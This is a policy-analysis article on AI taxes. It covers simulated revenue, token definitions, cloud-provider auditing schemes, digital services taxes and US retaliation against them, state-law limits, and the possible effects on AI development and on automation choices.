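All these figures describe AI's present size. Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, simulates what taxes could collect if automation were nearly complete. In the simulation, 2,000 people work and own shares while businesses automate over 600 periods. Robots earn an ordinary competitive return, because manufacturers can always build more of them. The owner of the AI also charges a markup for its use, which Wossnig sets at a quarter of the value produced in office-type work, or about an eighth of the whole economy.

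Anthropic and OpenAI's worldwide sales equal less than half a percent of American output, so a levy on them would raise little now. If AI sales grew to an eighth of American output, about $3.75 trillion a year in today's economy, a 3 percent tax would collect $112 billion, enough to replace the payroll taxes on more than ten million $70,000 jobs.

But Wossnig assumes the size of the markup rather than deriving it from the model, based on evidence about markups at powerful companies in general. Wossnig points out that AI developers still lose money, and that the markup would shrink if competition made AI a cheap commodity. If the markup instead grew as automation spread, it could reach a quarter of output or even approach half.

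The main result is that corporate taxes, robot taxes and token taxes collect little of the markup in a country that imports its AI, such as Britain. The markup leaves the country as a license fee, which the customer deducts, and the AI's owner pays little tax where the customer is. A tax on AI revenue earned in the country collects some of the markup, as does a withholding tax on the fee when it crosses the border. The withholding rate in the simulation is 30 percent, higher than tax treaties usually allow.

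Wossnig recommends progressive taxes and wealth taxes for the United States because the owners live in the country trying to raise the revenue. H.R. 10044's tax on companies' receipts from AI services is still closer than its tax on tokens to the kind that works in the model, because it applies to the markup along with the rest of the receipts.

In the simulation, a government that promises everyone an income but taxes incomes at only 15 percent falls into debt that keeps compounding, even if it owns a large share of the country's businesses. With a 30 percent income tax, it stays solvent. This is a reason to doubt that a stock transfer like Senator Sanders' could pay for a basic income without higher general taxes. However, the model assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can, so it fits a mature automated economy better than the first years of layoffs.

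### When the money would arrive

At 3 percent of American sales, the levy would have raised about $28 million from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 and $340 million in the same quarter of 2026. AI sales have grown rapidly, while American employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying off large numbers of workers. So far, most of the revenue would have arrived before it was needed.

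A government could save the money in a reserve, as Weinberg's lockbox would. If the fund received $2 billion in its first year and 30 percent more each year after that, it would hold $18 billion after five years. That could pay Kelly's benefit increase once for almost 1.4 million people. H.R. 10044 instead emphasizes permanent public jobs, whose salaries would use up the money every year.

Growth of 30 percent a year is far from certain. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, and the company warns investors in its prospectus that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all." OpenAI's annualized revenue didn't grow between the end of September and the end of November, when it was 20 percent below what the company had hoped for. If Congress had based its budget on the revenue OpenAI hoped for, a 3 percent levy on the company's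 American sales would have raised about $250 million a year less than planned.

The effect of a drop in AI spending on the fund depends on the cause. If customers found that AI didn't work well enough and halved their spending, the fund would get $1 billion instead of $2 billion, but fewer people would lose their jobs to AI. The workers hurt most would be those at AI companies and data centers, and if the fund had saved nothing, it would have little to offer them.

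A price war would be worse for the fund. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's strong third quarter partly to aggressive price cuts. If prices fell by 80 percent and customers used three times as much AI, spending would drop by 40 percent, and the fund would receive $1.2 billion. Revenue would fall even though employers were getting three times as much work out of AI, whereas supporters of a levy usually assume that its revenue will rise with displacement.

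The levy would also depend on very few payers. Anthropic accounts for 62 percent of the two developers' combined run rate, and most of its revenue comes from token use, which customers can cut back at any time. Only about 250 of its customers pay more than $10 million a year. If a few dozen of them moved their work to a supplier the levy didn't cover, the fund's income would drop noticeably.

A tax on data centers might raise steadier revenue, because developers sign long contracts for computing. Anthropic has committed to pay $69.8 billion for computing and infrastructure by the end of September 2027. If American data center operators received all of it, Senator Wyden's tax at 3 percent would collect $2.1 billion, about as much as a levy on both developers' American sales. Anthropic would owe those payments even if its sales stopped growing. But a developer that couldn't pay would have to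 renegotiate, and the data center tax would lose revenue too.

Kelly's bill deals with timing by borrowing the first $30 billion from the Treasury. A 3 percent levy on AI sales alone would take 15 years to repay the loan at $2 billion a year, or about six and a half years if its revenue grew by 30 percent annually. Kelly's taxes on digital advertising and excess profits could shorten that considerably. Any tax revenue the fund used for repayment would not be available for the next group of displaced workers.

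## Whether an AI tax can be defined, measured and collected

The revenue estimates so far assume that a tax office can recognize an AI sale and measure it. It mostly can for a percentage tax on what developers charge outside customers, because buyer and seller both keep invoices. A fixed charge per token is harder to administer, because each developer decides what counts as a token. The hardest case is AI output that nobody buys separately, such as the free AI-written answers in a search engine, or a letter that an insurer drafts with a downloaded model on its own machines.

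### Each developer defines its own token

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. It often keeps common English words whole but splits rarer words, and text in many other languages, into more pieces. The splits below are made up, but real tokenizers behave similarly.

| Sentence | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| English, first model | The · policyholder · reported · water · damage | 5 |
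| English, second model | The · policy · holder · reported · water · damage | 6 |
| German, second model | Der · Versicher · ungs · nehmer · meld · ete · Wasser · schaden | 8 |

If the tax were a fixed charge per token, a user would pay a third more tax to send this sentence to the second model in German than in English.

A developer can also change how many tokens the same text produces from one model to the next. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, ran the same text through two versions of Anthropic's Claude and got 5,039 tokens with Opus 4.6 and 7,335 with Opus 4.7. Anthropic had changed the tokenizer but not the price per token, so the text cost 46 percent more to process. A 30-page document produced only 8 percent more tokens. Across 483 user submissions, the average increase was about 37 percent, according to The Decoder's *First token counts reveal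 Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6*.

Both kinds of tax would have risen by 46 percent on Willison's text, but the percentage tax would have risen only because the customer was paying more. A fixed charge per token is also easier for a developer to avoid. If the developer redesigned its tokenizer so that each token covered twice as much text, and doubled the price per token, customers would pay the same and a percentage tax would raise the same amount, but a fixed charge would raise half as much. The developer could also stop billing by the token and charge an insurer $2 for each claim its model handles. A 3 percent tax would still collect 6 cents, but to collect a fixed charge, someone would have to find out how many tokens the claim used.

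Douglas Holtz-Eakin of the American Action Forum told Bloomberg Government that it is hard to say what one token is, and that a tax without an identifiable base is "in trouble." His objection is strong against Tom Steyer's proposal, made during his 2026 campaign for governor of California, to charge large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data. If the unit were a token, even a hundredth of a cent would be $100 per million tokens, four times what Anthropic charged for text written by Opus 4.7. The objection is much weaker against Dario Amodei's proposed tax of 3 percent of revenue, which doesn't depend on tokens.

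### Collecting the tax through cloud providers

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a conference paper by Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), has the most detailed collection scheme. It favors taxing tokens at the point of sale by adding a percentage to the bill. AI companies below a revenue threshold would owe nothing, and rates could differ by type of model and by language.

Developers often run their models on a cloud provider's computers, so Irwin and colleagues would make the cloud provider the government's intermediary. It would keep its own record of token use, check the developer's figures and report the tax due. The checks have three stages:

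1. The cloud provider compares the developer's token counts with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it applies a standard rate based on average use for that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway.
3. If that fails too, the developer has to show outside auditors how the model generated its text.

Suppose a developer reports 500 tokens per request for a million requests, but similar models average 2,000. At the second stage, the developer would owe tax on 2 billion tokens instead of 500 million. The same method would overtax a developer with an unusually efficient model, so developers would need a way to appeal.

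Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only the third stage works today, and that developers will resist it because it could expose trade secrets. Customers never see much of what a model produces. Most major providers bill for the long notes that reasoning models write before they answer, but return only the answer, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that audits relying on a provider's own evidence can miss a 51 percent overstatement even when the customer sees all the reasoning. Auditors with access to the model itself do better, needing only about 70 queries to catch a provider that misreported in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025).

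These studies look for companies that overcharge customers by reporting too many tokens, whereas a taxed company would gain by reporting too few. A company would find it hard to do both. If it billed an insurer for 10 million tokens and told the government it sold 5 million, the insurer's expense records would contradict it. Tax officials could compare invoices with company accounts, as they do for other sales taxes, without counting tokens. Senator Sanders' bill would make this easier because, according to BillTrack50, it requires information reporting on purchases from AI businesses.

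The three stages seem more elaborate than necessary for ordinary sales. Token counts matter most when there is no invoice, but in those cases the cloud provider is also least likely to be independent of the developer. Google, for example, runs its Gemini models in its own data centers. Irwin and colleagues would put the same duties on a company that is both developer and cloud provider, so Google would be checking itself.

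### What is left if businesses are exempt

Irwin and colleagues adopt Korinek and Lockwood's exemption for sales between businesses, which would remove most of the tax base. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic and OpenAI have American sales of about $72 billion a year. If businesses account for 85 percent of Anthropic's sales and 40 percent of OpenAI's, which is only a guess, about $23 billion would remain taxable. A 3 percent tax would then raise around $700 million a year, compared with $2.2 billion without the exemption, before any drop in sales caused by the tax.

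Students and retirees with chatbot subscriptions would pay part of that $700 million, so the exemption is a poor fit for a worker fund if the fund is meant to charge those who profit from displacement. Steyer wanted the reverse, a tax on "large-scale corporate AI use" that exempted consumers.

Either rule requires sellers to know which customers are businesses. In countries with a value-added tax, a business can give the seller its tax registration number. The United States has no such tax, so AI companies would probably need exemption certificates like the ones wholesalers collect under state sales taxes. A freelance translator with a $20 subscription might not bother filing one to save 60 cents a month. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation would have countries extend their value-added taxes to digital services they don't yet cover, instead of creating a separate AI tax.

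### Taxing computation instead

A government could tax floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs to train or run a model. Irwin and colleagues concede that this might be easier to audit, and cloud providers already record how much computing their clients use. The tax could cover training, which a token tax misses, and open-weight models run on rented servers.

Their main objection is that computation is a poor measure of the work AI replaces. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and the model's developer then halves the calculations this takes. The computation tax falls by half, although the website is worth as much as before. They say a token tax would stay the same.

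That is true of a fixed charge per token, but their own tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also fall by half if competition forced the developer to halve its price. Gordon and Patel raise a similar objection to a tax on training, whose base shrinks as training gets more efficient.

A better objection, which also applies to data center taxes, is that a developer could train a model in another country and sell it to Americans without paying the tax. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two taxes, which would cover more AI activity but tax some of it twice.

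### AI inside search engines and office software

Suppose a software company sells an office package for $22 a month, or $30 with an AI assistant. The assistant's share of the price is clearly $8, and a 3 percent tax on it is 24 cents. If the company then stops selling the cheaper version, it can tell the tax office that the assistant accounts for $1 of the $30, and the tax office no longer has a separate price to check that against.

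Congress could tax the whole $30, but that would tax spreadsheets and email as if they were AI. It could let the company divide the price according to its costs, but the company would calculate those costs in its own favor. Sanders would separate the AI business from the rest of the company, which is a drastic step if the purpose is only to measure sales. The token calculation in H.R. 10044 instead uses the market value of the tokens a company processes, so the price of the package doesn't matter.

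The same calculation could apply to search, where users pay nothing, but the tax might not raise much. Suppose a search engine writes a billion AI answers a day, each 500 tokens long, using a small model whose tokens sell for 50 cents per million. The tokens would be worth $250,000 a day, or about $91 million a year, and the bill's 2 percent token rate would raise $1.8 million a year. The advertising beside those answers could easily bring in billions. A tax on advertising revenue would collect far more, although most of that money would have little to do with AI.

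### AI that a company runs for itself

No sale takes place when a developer's staff use its own model, or when an insurer runs an open-weight model. The developer's use is easier to value, because the developer usually sells the same model to others. If its staff use a trillion tokens a year and the list price is $5 per million, the tokens are worth $5 million, and a 2 percent tax comes to $100,000. The developer would argue for using the discounted price its largest customers pay, or its running costs, which might be only $1 per million and would reduce the tax to $20,000. H.R. 10044 specifies fair market value, which rules out using running costs but not the discounted price. If the developer never sells the model, officials would have to find a comparable one that is sold.

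Internal use also produces no customer invoice to check the trillion against, so the government would need auditors who can inspect a company's systems.

Irwin and colleagues treat open-weight models as an unsolved problem. They suggest research into an international registry of advanced processors and into hardware that could report how its owner uses it. Officials could learn from the registry that an insurer owns 100 processors, but not whether it uses them to draft letters or model hurricane damage. Reporting built into the hardware might show this, but it would have to protect customers' data and keep costs reasonable. An insurer that runs $1 million worth of tokens a year on its own machines would owe only $30,000 at 3 percent, and a single careful inspection could cost a large part of that.

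A low tax rate gives companies less reason to avoid the tax by running AI on their own servers. A company that spends $50,000 a year on tokens would save $1,500 by escaping a 3 percent tax, far too little to pay for servers and someone to maintain them. A company that spends $10 million would save $300,000, which might pay for an engineer or two. Anthropic has only about 250 customers of that size, but they are the ones best able to leave. At 10 percent, each of them would save $1 million, and many more would consider leaving.

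The government could instead tax the processors when companies buy them. Few companies sell them, so the tax would be simple to collect, and it would cover an insurer that runs its own model. A 3 percent tax on a $400,000 server is $12,000. But a company would owe the same amount if it used the server only to model hurricanes, and most economists advise against this kind of tax on business equipment.

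### Resellers and foreign sellers

If an AI developer sells $200,000 of tokens to a software firm, which then charges an insurer $500,000 for a service that uses them, a 5 percent tax on both sales raises $35,000 and taxes the tokens twice. A credit like the one in a value-added tax would prevent this. The developer would still pay $10,000, but the software firm would subtract that from the $25,000 due on its own sale and pay $15,000. That $15,000 would be a tax on the $300,000 the software firm added, much of which may be ordinary programming and customer support.

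Taxing only the developer's sale would avoid that and raise $10,000. But when one company makes both the model and the product, there is no sale of tokens to tax. Officials would have to estimate the value of the tokens it uses, or the tax would favor Microsoft or Google over the small software firm.

Another common objection is that American companies would buy from foreign suppliers to avoid the tax. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, summarizes the argument that a tax on providers in effect subsidizes models running abroad. This objection holds only if the tax depends on the provider's location. Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens where the customer uses them. If a Canadian seller didn't register to collect the tax, its American customer could owe it directly, as businesses in most states already do when they buy taxable goods from a seller that hasn't charged sales tax.

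That should work for most companies with audited accounts. It would be harder with a multinational insurer, which could buy all its tokens through an office in Dublin for its clerks in Ohio to use. Congress would need a rule for dividing such purchases, perhaps by where the employees work. Consumers could also subscribe through a foreign website, but few would do so to save 60 cents a month.

### Digital services taxes as a trial run

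Governments have already tried taxing technology companies' sales in a country through digital services taxes, partly because profits are easy to move abroad. Suppose a company collects £100 million from British customers and pays £95 million to an affiliate in a low-tax country for the right to use the affiliate's software. It reports £5 million of profit in Britain and owes £1.25 million at the 25 percent corporate rate. A 2 percent tax on revenue would collect £2 million, regardless of the payment to the affiliate.

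Britain's tax applies to search engines, social media and online marketplaces. A company pays if it earns more than £500 million a year worldwide from these activities and more than £25 million of that from British users. The first £25 million from British users is exempt. France taxes online marketplaces and targeted advertising at 3 percent, with thresholds of €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France.

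Britain's digital services tax raised £358 million in its first year, about 30 percent more than the government had forecast, according to the National Audit Office. Five companies paid 90 percent of it. France collected about €280 million from its own digital services tax for 2019. Annual revenue has since more than doubled in both countries. These taxes have therefore proved practical to collect, at least from a few very large companies that keep good records, and the biggest AI developers fit that description.

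Britain's digital services tax lets companies with low profit margins pay less, and those that lose money on the taxed services can pay nothing. An AI revenue tax with the same rule would currently collect nothing from OpenAI, so Congress would have to leave the rule out to collect revenue from the company now.

Large platforms openly passed the taxes on to sellers and advertisers. Amazon raised its fees for sellers by 3 percent in France and 2 percent in Britain, matching the tax rates. Google added 2 percent to the bill for ads shown in Britain, and later did the same in France.

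A customer who is billed a surcharge for a tax may not bear the tax in the end. Google sells most ads by auction, so an advertiser who expects to pay 2 percent more can bid about 2 percent less, and Google's revenue falls. Amazon's sellers can't do this because Amazon sets the fees. AI developers mostly publish a price per token, as Amazon publishes its fees, so their smaller customers should expect to pay most of a levy, though customers that spend millions could bargain for lower prices.

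### American retaliation

Digital services taxes fall mainly on American companies, and the US government has opposed them under both parties. It has done so mainly through Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs on countries whose trade practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. In June 2021, the US Trade Representative announced tariffs over these taxes and immediately suspended them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 301 Investigation Digital Services Taxes*. That autumn, the countries under investigation reached agreements with the United States, and the tariffs never took effect, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). The European countries expected a global tax agreement to replace their own taxes, but it hasn't.

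President Trump reopened the dispute over digital services taxes in February 2025. He told the Trade Representative to decide whether to renew investigations of France, Britain and four other countries, and to consider investigating others, including Canada, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *RPC Digital Service Tax Memo*. Canada dropped its tax that June after Trump broke off trade talks. French lawmakers who wanted a steep increase in their country's tax scaled it back to 6 percent after American officials objected, the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration warns France and other nations about tax on Big Tech* reported. The Trade Representative also threatened fees or restrictions on European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

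The threats grew in 2026. In April, the Trade Representative said he had possible Section 301 actions on digital trade barriers "in draft" (Hubacker, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*, 2026). On June 26, Trump promised a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. More than a dozen countries already had one (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026).

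Trump may lack the legal power to carry out his new threat quickly. In February, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers, and TaxProf Blog's *Mocking Up the Digital Services Tax War Games* (2026) questions how realistic the threat is after that decision. He can still use Section 301, but it requires an investigation first. In July, he announced one into the European Union, but over its fines on American technology companies rather than its members' taxes (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). On November 25, the Trade Representative's office published findings against 14 economies, but they concern excess manufacturing capacity and do not include any digital tax in the case (USTR, 2026).

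The United States would mostly be taxing its own companies, so an American levy would not run into this problem. Britain or France would face it if they taxed tokens to help their own displaced workers. Irwin and colleagues recommend that such countries act as a group, because the United States would find it harder to punish the whole European Union than one member. Twelve months of threats have made even acting together look risky. However, if Congress taxed AI revenue at home, it would weaken the argument that a similar tax abroad is unfair.

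### What American states can tax

Some states may want to tax AI before Congress does, but the Internet Tax Freedom Act restricts them in ways it doesn't restrict Congress. The federal law, passed in 1998 and permanent since 2016, forbids states and cities to tax something sold online unless they also tax "similar" things sold in other ways.

Maryland tested the limits in 2021 with the country's first tax on digital advertising, which was to help fund its schools, as Bramwell (2026), in *Maryland Fight for Digital Ad Tax is Not Over—Yet*, reports. The tax covered companies with at least $100 million in worldwide revenue. Rates ran from 2.5 to 10 percent, and bigger companies paid more. On August 14, 2026, the Maryland Tax Court ruled it invalid in cases brought by Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock. Megally, Wingfield and Enriquez (2026), in *Ad Infinitum*, describe four grounds:

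- **Internet Tax Freedom Act:** Online ads are similar to print, broadcast and billboard ads, which Maryland doesn't tax.
- **Commerce Clause:** The threshold and rates depend on sales outside Maryland, which puts national companies at a disadvantage.
- **Due process:** By setting the rate according to worldwide revenue, Maryland in effect taxes business done elsewhere.
- **First Amendment:** An exemption for companies that "primarily" provide "news" defines neither word.

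To illustrate the second and third grounds, suppose two companies each sell $50 million of ads in Maryland. The one with $200 million in worldwide revenue pays 2.5 percent, or $1.25 million, while the one with more than $15 billion pays 10 percent, or $5 million. A state AI tax that applied only to giant companies, as most federal proposals would, could fail on the same grounds. A threshold based on sales within the state would probably be safer.

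The Maryland Tax Court found the state's digital advertising tax invalid in three cases and ordered refunds with interest for the 2022 tax year, according to PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026). Maryland appealed in September. MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026) calls the decision an agency ruling, because the Tax Court is an administrative body. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. Illinois, Utah and Washington have passed similar taxes, and Utah and Washington already face lawsuits, according to TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026).

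In an earlier case, a federal appeals court struck down the part of Maryland's law that barred companies from passing the tax on to customers, calling it a restriction on speech, MSLaw explains. A state that wants AI companies to absorb a levy can't simply forbid them to add it to customers' bills.

For AI, the question is which services count as similar. If Maryland taxed claims letters drafted by a model but not those drafted by a firm of clerks, a developer could sue on the same grounds as Google. The state could cite a 2020 Washington case, in which the research company Gartner argued that its online library was similar to research delivered by people. The court disagreed because the library ran on software. By that reasoning, an AI drafting service isn't similar to a clerk's. But if a state justifies its tax by saying that AI does clerks' work, the developer's best argument would be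 that the state itself has described the two services as similar.

States would have more trouble taxing the same software when it is delivered in two ways. A state might tax an insurer for using a model over the internet but not for buying that model already installed on a server, although the two products are almost identical. Exempting models that companies run themselves could therefore cause the whole tax to fail, even though the exemption seems like a harmless way to avoid a hard problem.

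The safest choice for a state is to extend its ordinary sales tax to all software and digital services, online or not, including AI. Even the model state law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for legislators, would allow this. The text in the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* would ban taxes on AI computing power, but allow sales taxes on online AI services if they apply equally to other software delivered the same way. A tax that broad would raise dependable money. But it would tax a dentist's booking software at the same rate as a model that replaces claims clerks, so the state would have to justify a worker fund on some ground other than making AI companies pay for the jobs they eliminate.

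## Whether a tax would slow AI development or redirect it

A tax on AI could slow the technology if customers used less AI, developers had less money for new models, or both moved work to other countries. It could also change what kind of AI companies build, which some economists would see as its main benefit. A 3 percent levy on sales would probably have little effect of either kind, except at developers that are short of cash. Higher rates and taxes on equipment could have much larger effects.

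### Less use

A tax on tokens or AI sales reduces use when sellers raise their prices to cover it. Customers first give up the uses that were barely worth paying for. A 3 percent tax can't eliminate many of these, because AI is getting cheaper so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given result falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, an insurer waiting for AI to become cheap enough to read medical records would wait about four days longer under a 3 percent tax passed on in full, and about two weeks longer under a 10 percent tax.

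Most customers would notice the tax more than that, because the prices they actually pay fall much more slowly. A 3 percent tax would cancel nearly three months of price cuts at Anthropic's third-quarter pace. The company's revenue still grew 47 percent that quarter, so a price difference of a few percent evidently didn't decide how much AI its customers bought.

Irwin and colleagues consider an objection based on Jevons paradox. In the 19th century, William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because engine power became cheaper. If cheaper AI spreads in the same way, a tax would hold back many uses that nobody has thought of yet. Irwin and colleagues reply that governments could wait to impose the tax until AI has transformed economic growth. That would protect early adoption, but a worker fund would have nothing saved for the people who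 lost their jobs in the meantime.

### What happened in South Korea

South Korea's experience suggests that a small tax change does not always have a small effect. The country gives companies a tax credit for buying automated equipment, including industrial robots. In 2018, the government cut the credit from 5 to 3 percent of the purchase price for medium-sized companies and from 3 to 1 percent for large ones, but kept it at 7 percent for small ones. A $100,000 robot therefore cost a medium-sized or large company $2,000 more than before.

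In a chapter of *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* written with four coauthors, Braun (2026) reports that robot installations in Korean industries fell about 30 percent relative to the same industries in Japan after the credit was reduced. Within Korea, the decline was steeper in industries where more companies had lost part of the credit.

A 2 percent price increase seems too small to explain a drop that large. The cut came from a new government that was raising other taxes on large companies, so executives may have expected further increases. The 30 percent figure is also uncertain. When the researchers measured the decline in numbers of robots rather than percentages, they still found a decline, but it was not statistically significant.

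On average, the companies that lost part of the credit did not hire significantly more people. The financially stronger ones did, by about 4 percent, but their total wage bill barely changed, so the new employees were probably lower-paid. These companies also kept investing, and their sales and profits improved. Braun concludes that the old credit had encouraged them to buy robots that weren't worth the money. Companies with less access to cash cut their investment by 5 to 5.5 percentage points of total assets and hired no extra staff.

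Both sides can find support in this research. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, says in its summary that affected firms increased employment, but the detailed results support this only for the stronger firms. ITIF (2026) correctly reports no significant average effect on jobs, but it says the credit for large firms was cut from 7 to 3 percent, which is twice the actual reduction. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2025) calls for the government to raise the credit to 10 percent for companies of every size.

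The results apply better to Senator Warner's plan to withdraw a tax break for data center equipment than to a levy on AI sales, because a company buys a robot once and keeps it for years but can change its token spending every month. Robots and AI may also affect jobs differently. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*, a Bank of Korea paper found that Korean companies with robots employed about 2 percent fewer people than those without, while companies that adopted AI employed more. But growing companies may have been quicker to try AI, and the AI they tried was far less capable than today's.

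### Less money for new models

AI developers that lose money resemble the Korean companies that were short of cash. A developer that can't raise its prices has to pay a sales tax out of the cash it uses to train its next model. The four-day comparison doesn't account for this.

A 3 percent levy on American sales would have cost Anthropic about $340 million in the third quarter of 2026. If the company had absorbed all of it, its operating loss of $567 million would have been 60 percent larger. OpenAI would have owed about $200 million, assuming two-thirds of its sales are American. That is only 1.5 percent of its $13.5 billion operating loss, but its investors would have had to cover it. Google could pay the levy from its advertising profits, so even a single-rate tax might give it an advantage over younger rivals.

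Small software firms with thin margins would struggle more, because even a low tax on sales can take most of their profit unless they raise their prices.

Investors also consider what a developer might earn in the future. If they expect it eventually to keep 25 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, a 3 percent tax on sales would take 12 percent of that profit if the developer absorbed it. Investors might then pay $8.8 billion for a stake they would otherwise have valued at $10 billion. The developer could sell a larger stake to make up the difference, or buy less computing power.

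A tax on equipment reduces investment more directly. Braun cites an American study in which a 20-point increase in bonus depreciation raised investment in eligible equipment by 10 to 17 percent. In another study, investment fell 17 to 20 percent when a government abolished a 40 percent bonus. Warner's bill would cut the bonus for AI data centers from 100 percent to zero. The effect could be smaller than these studies imply while shortages of chips and electricity keep some companies from building as much as they want, with or without the tax break. It would probably still be larger than the effect of a 3 percent sales levy.

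### Taxes and American inventors

Opponents of AI taxes often cite research on inventors. *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2021) followed Americans who had patented since 1920 and compared their output with the taxes in their states. To separate the effect of taxes from that of the local economy, it relied partly on changes in federal tax rates, which no single state controls.

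When the share of income that companies keep after tax falls by 3 percent, say from 75 cents of each dollar to 72.75 cents, a state loses roughly 4 to 8 percent of its patents. Most of this loss happens because inventors choose to live in other states. An individual inventor who works for a company produces only about 1.5 percent fewer patents, and the average quality of those patents, measured by how often later patents cite them, doesn't fall.

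For a national levy, the smaller figure is the better guide, because a researcher who moves from California to Texas doesn't escape it. Moving abroad is harder, and Akcigit and colleagues expect people to respond less to tax differences between countries than between states. They cite earlier work showing that top tax rates have almost no effect on how many star inventors stay in their home country.

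Even the smaller figure comes from taxes on profits. Unlike those, a sales tax doesn't let a developer deduct the cost of its research, and its effect on profit depends on how much of the tax customers pay. If a developer with a 20 percent profit margin absorbs all of a 3 percent sales tax, it loses 15 percent of its profit, and the estimate for company inventors implies about 7 percent fewer patents. If customers pay four-fifths of the tax, the developer loses 3 percent of its profit, and the implied drop in patents is again 1.5 percent.

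These numbers give only a sense of scale. Patents are a poor measure of progress in AI, which depends heavily on computing power, and the calculation doesn't apply to a developer without profits. The study makes it hard to argue that taxes have no effect on innovation, but it doesn't show that a low levy on AI sales would do serious damage.

### Foreign and open-weight competitors

Whether a levy helps foreign competitors depends mostly on whether Congress taxes sales to American customers or taxes American developers. An American company selling at home would be taxed either way, but the choice matters for foreign companies selling in the United States and for American companies selling abroad.

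| Sale | Levy on sales to American customers | Levy on American developers' worldwide sales |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sells to an insurer in Ohio | Taxed | Taxed |
| Anthropic sells to an insurer in Munich | Not taxed | Taxed |
| France's Mistral sells to an insurer in Ohio | Taxed | Not taxed |
| An American cloud company runs a Chinese open-weight model for an insurer in Ohio | Taxed | Not taxed |
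| An insurer in Ohio runs that model on its own machines | Not taxed, without a special rule | Not taxed |

A levy on American developers would give Mistral a 3 percent advantage with customers in both Ohio and Munich. It would also miss Chinese open-weight models sold by American cloud companies, because the Chinese developer may earn nothing from those sales. A levy on sales to American customers would remove most of the foreign advantage, as long as foreign sellers pay what they owe. It would still favor models that companies run themselves, whichever country the models come from.

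The levy on sales to American customers also gives developers no tax reason to leave, since they would owe the same amount from Toronto as from San Francisco. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes tied to a location, by contrast, could lead companies to move their data centers, the training of new models or the ownership of their software abroad.

Companies that use AI have foreign competitors too. In a commentary on Hyundai's humanoid robots, ITIF (2026) argues that slower adoption doesn't save jobs in the long run, because investment and production move to places where companies can raise productivity faster. The argument is reasonable for policies that keep companies from automating at all, but a low levy would prevent little automation. A 3 percent tax would raise costs by 0.15 percent for an exporter that spends 5 percent of its budget on AI. A rate high enough to save many jobs would be much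 more likely to send work abroad.

### The case for redirecting AI

Some economists care less about how fast AI develops than about what companies use it for. A hospital could buy AI that helps nurses diagnose patients, or AI that replaces the nurses who answer its phones. Both might save the same amount of money, but the first makes nurses more valuable.

According to Irwin and colleagues, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that a new technology brings broad prosperity only if it increases what additional workers can produce and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. In a 2023 policy memo with David Autor, they recommended equal tax rates on employing people and on owning equipment or algorithms, along with public funding for research on AI that complements human skills.

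Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have modeled when it makes sense to steer technology in this way. In their model, steering is worth more where the safety net is weak, because a government that can't compensate the losers has more reason to prevent the losses. As technology reduces the value of labor, the benefit of steering rises at first, then falls once jobs add so little that the government does better by redistributing income than by protecting them.

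Critics doubt that governments can tell good automation from bad. ITIF's *All Automation Is Good Automation* (2021) proposes letting companies decide whether a technology assists workers or replaces them, while the government provides temporary income and retraining to those who lose their jobs. An insurer, for example, knows its own claims department better than any official does, but it has no reason to count the costs its layoffs impose on others.

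### Layoffs that cost other companies their customers

One such cost is the lost consumer spending described in *The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas. Their mathematical model can be used to calculate how large a tax would correct it.

Suppose ten identical companies have jobs that pay $60,000 a year, and AI can do each job for $18,000, which saves $42,000. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income at these ten companies. Each job replaced by AI therefore reduces the companies' combined sales by $21,000, but the company that replaced the worker loses only $2,100 of that.

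In this example, the cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to automate to $60,000 for the hardest. A company deciding alone keeps replacing people until that cost reaches $39,900, which is $42,000 minus its own $2,100 in lost sales. By then it has replaced about two-thirds of its jobs. If the ten companies could decide together, they would count the full $21,000 in lost sales and stop at 35 percent.

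Because they can't, all ten end up poorer. Automating 35 percent of jobs would raise each company's yearly profit by $3,675 per original job, while automating two-thirds raises it by only about $700. A company that held back alone would give up its own savings and still suffer from the other nine's layoffs. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore don't expect voluntary restraint to last.

The tax that corrects this equals the $18,900 in sales that the other nine companies lose for each replaced job. It would more than double the $18,000 cost of the AI. A 3 percent token tax would add only $540, so the model supports a tax 35 times as large.

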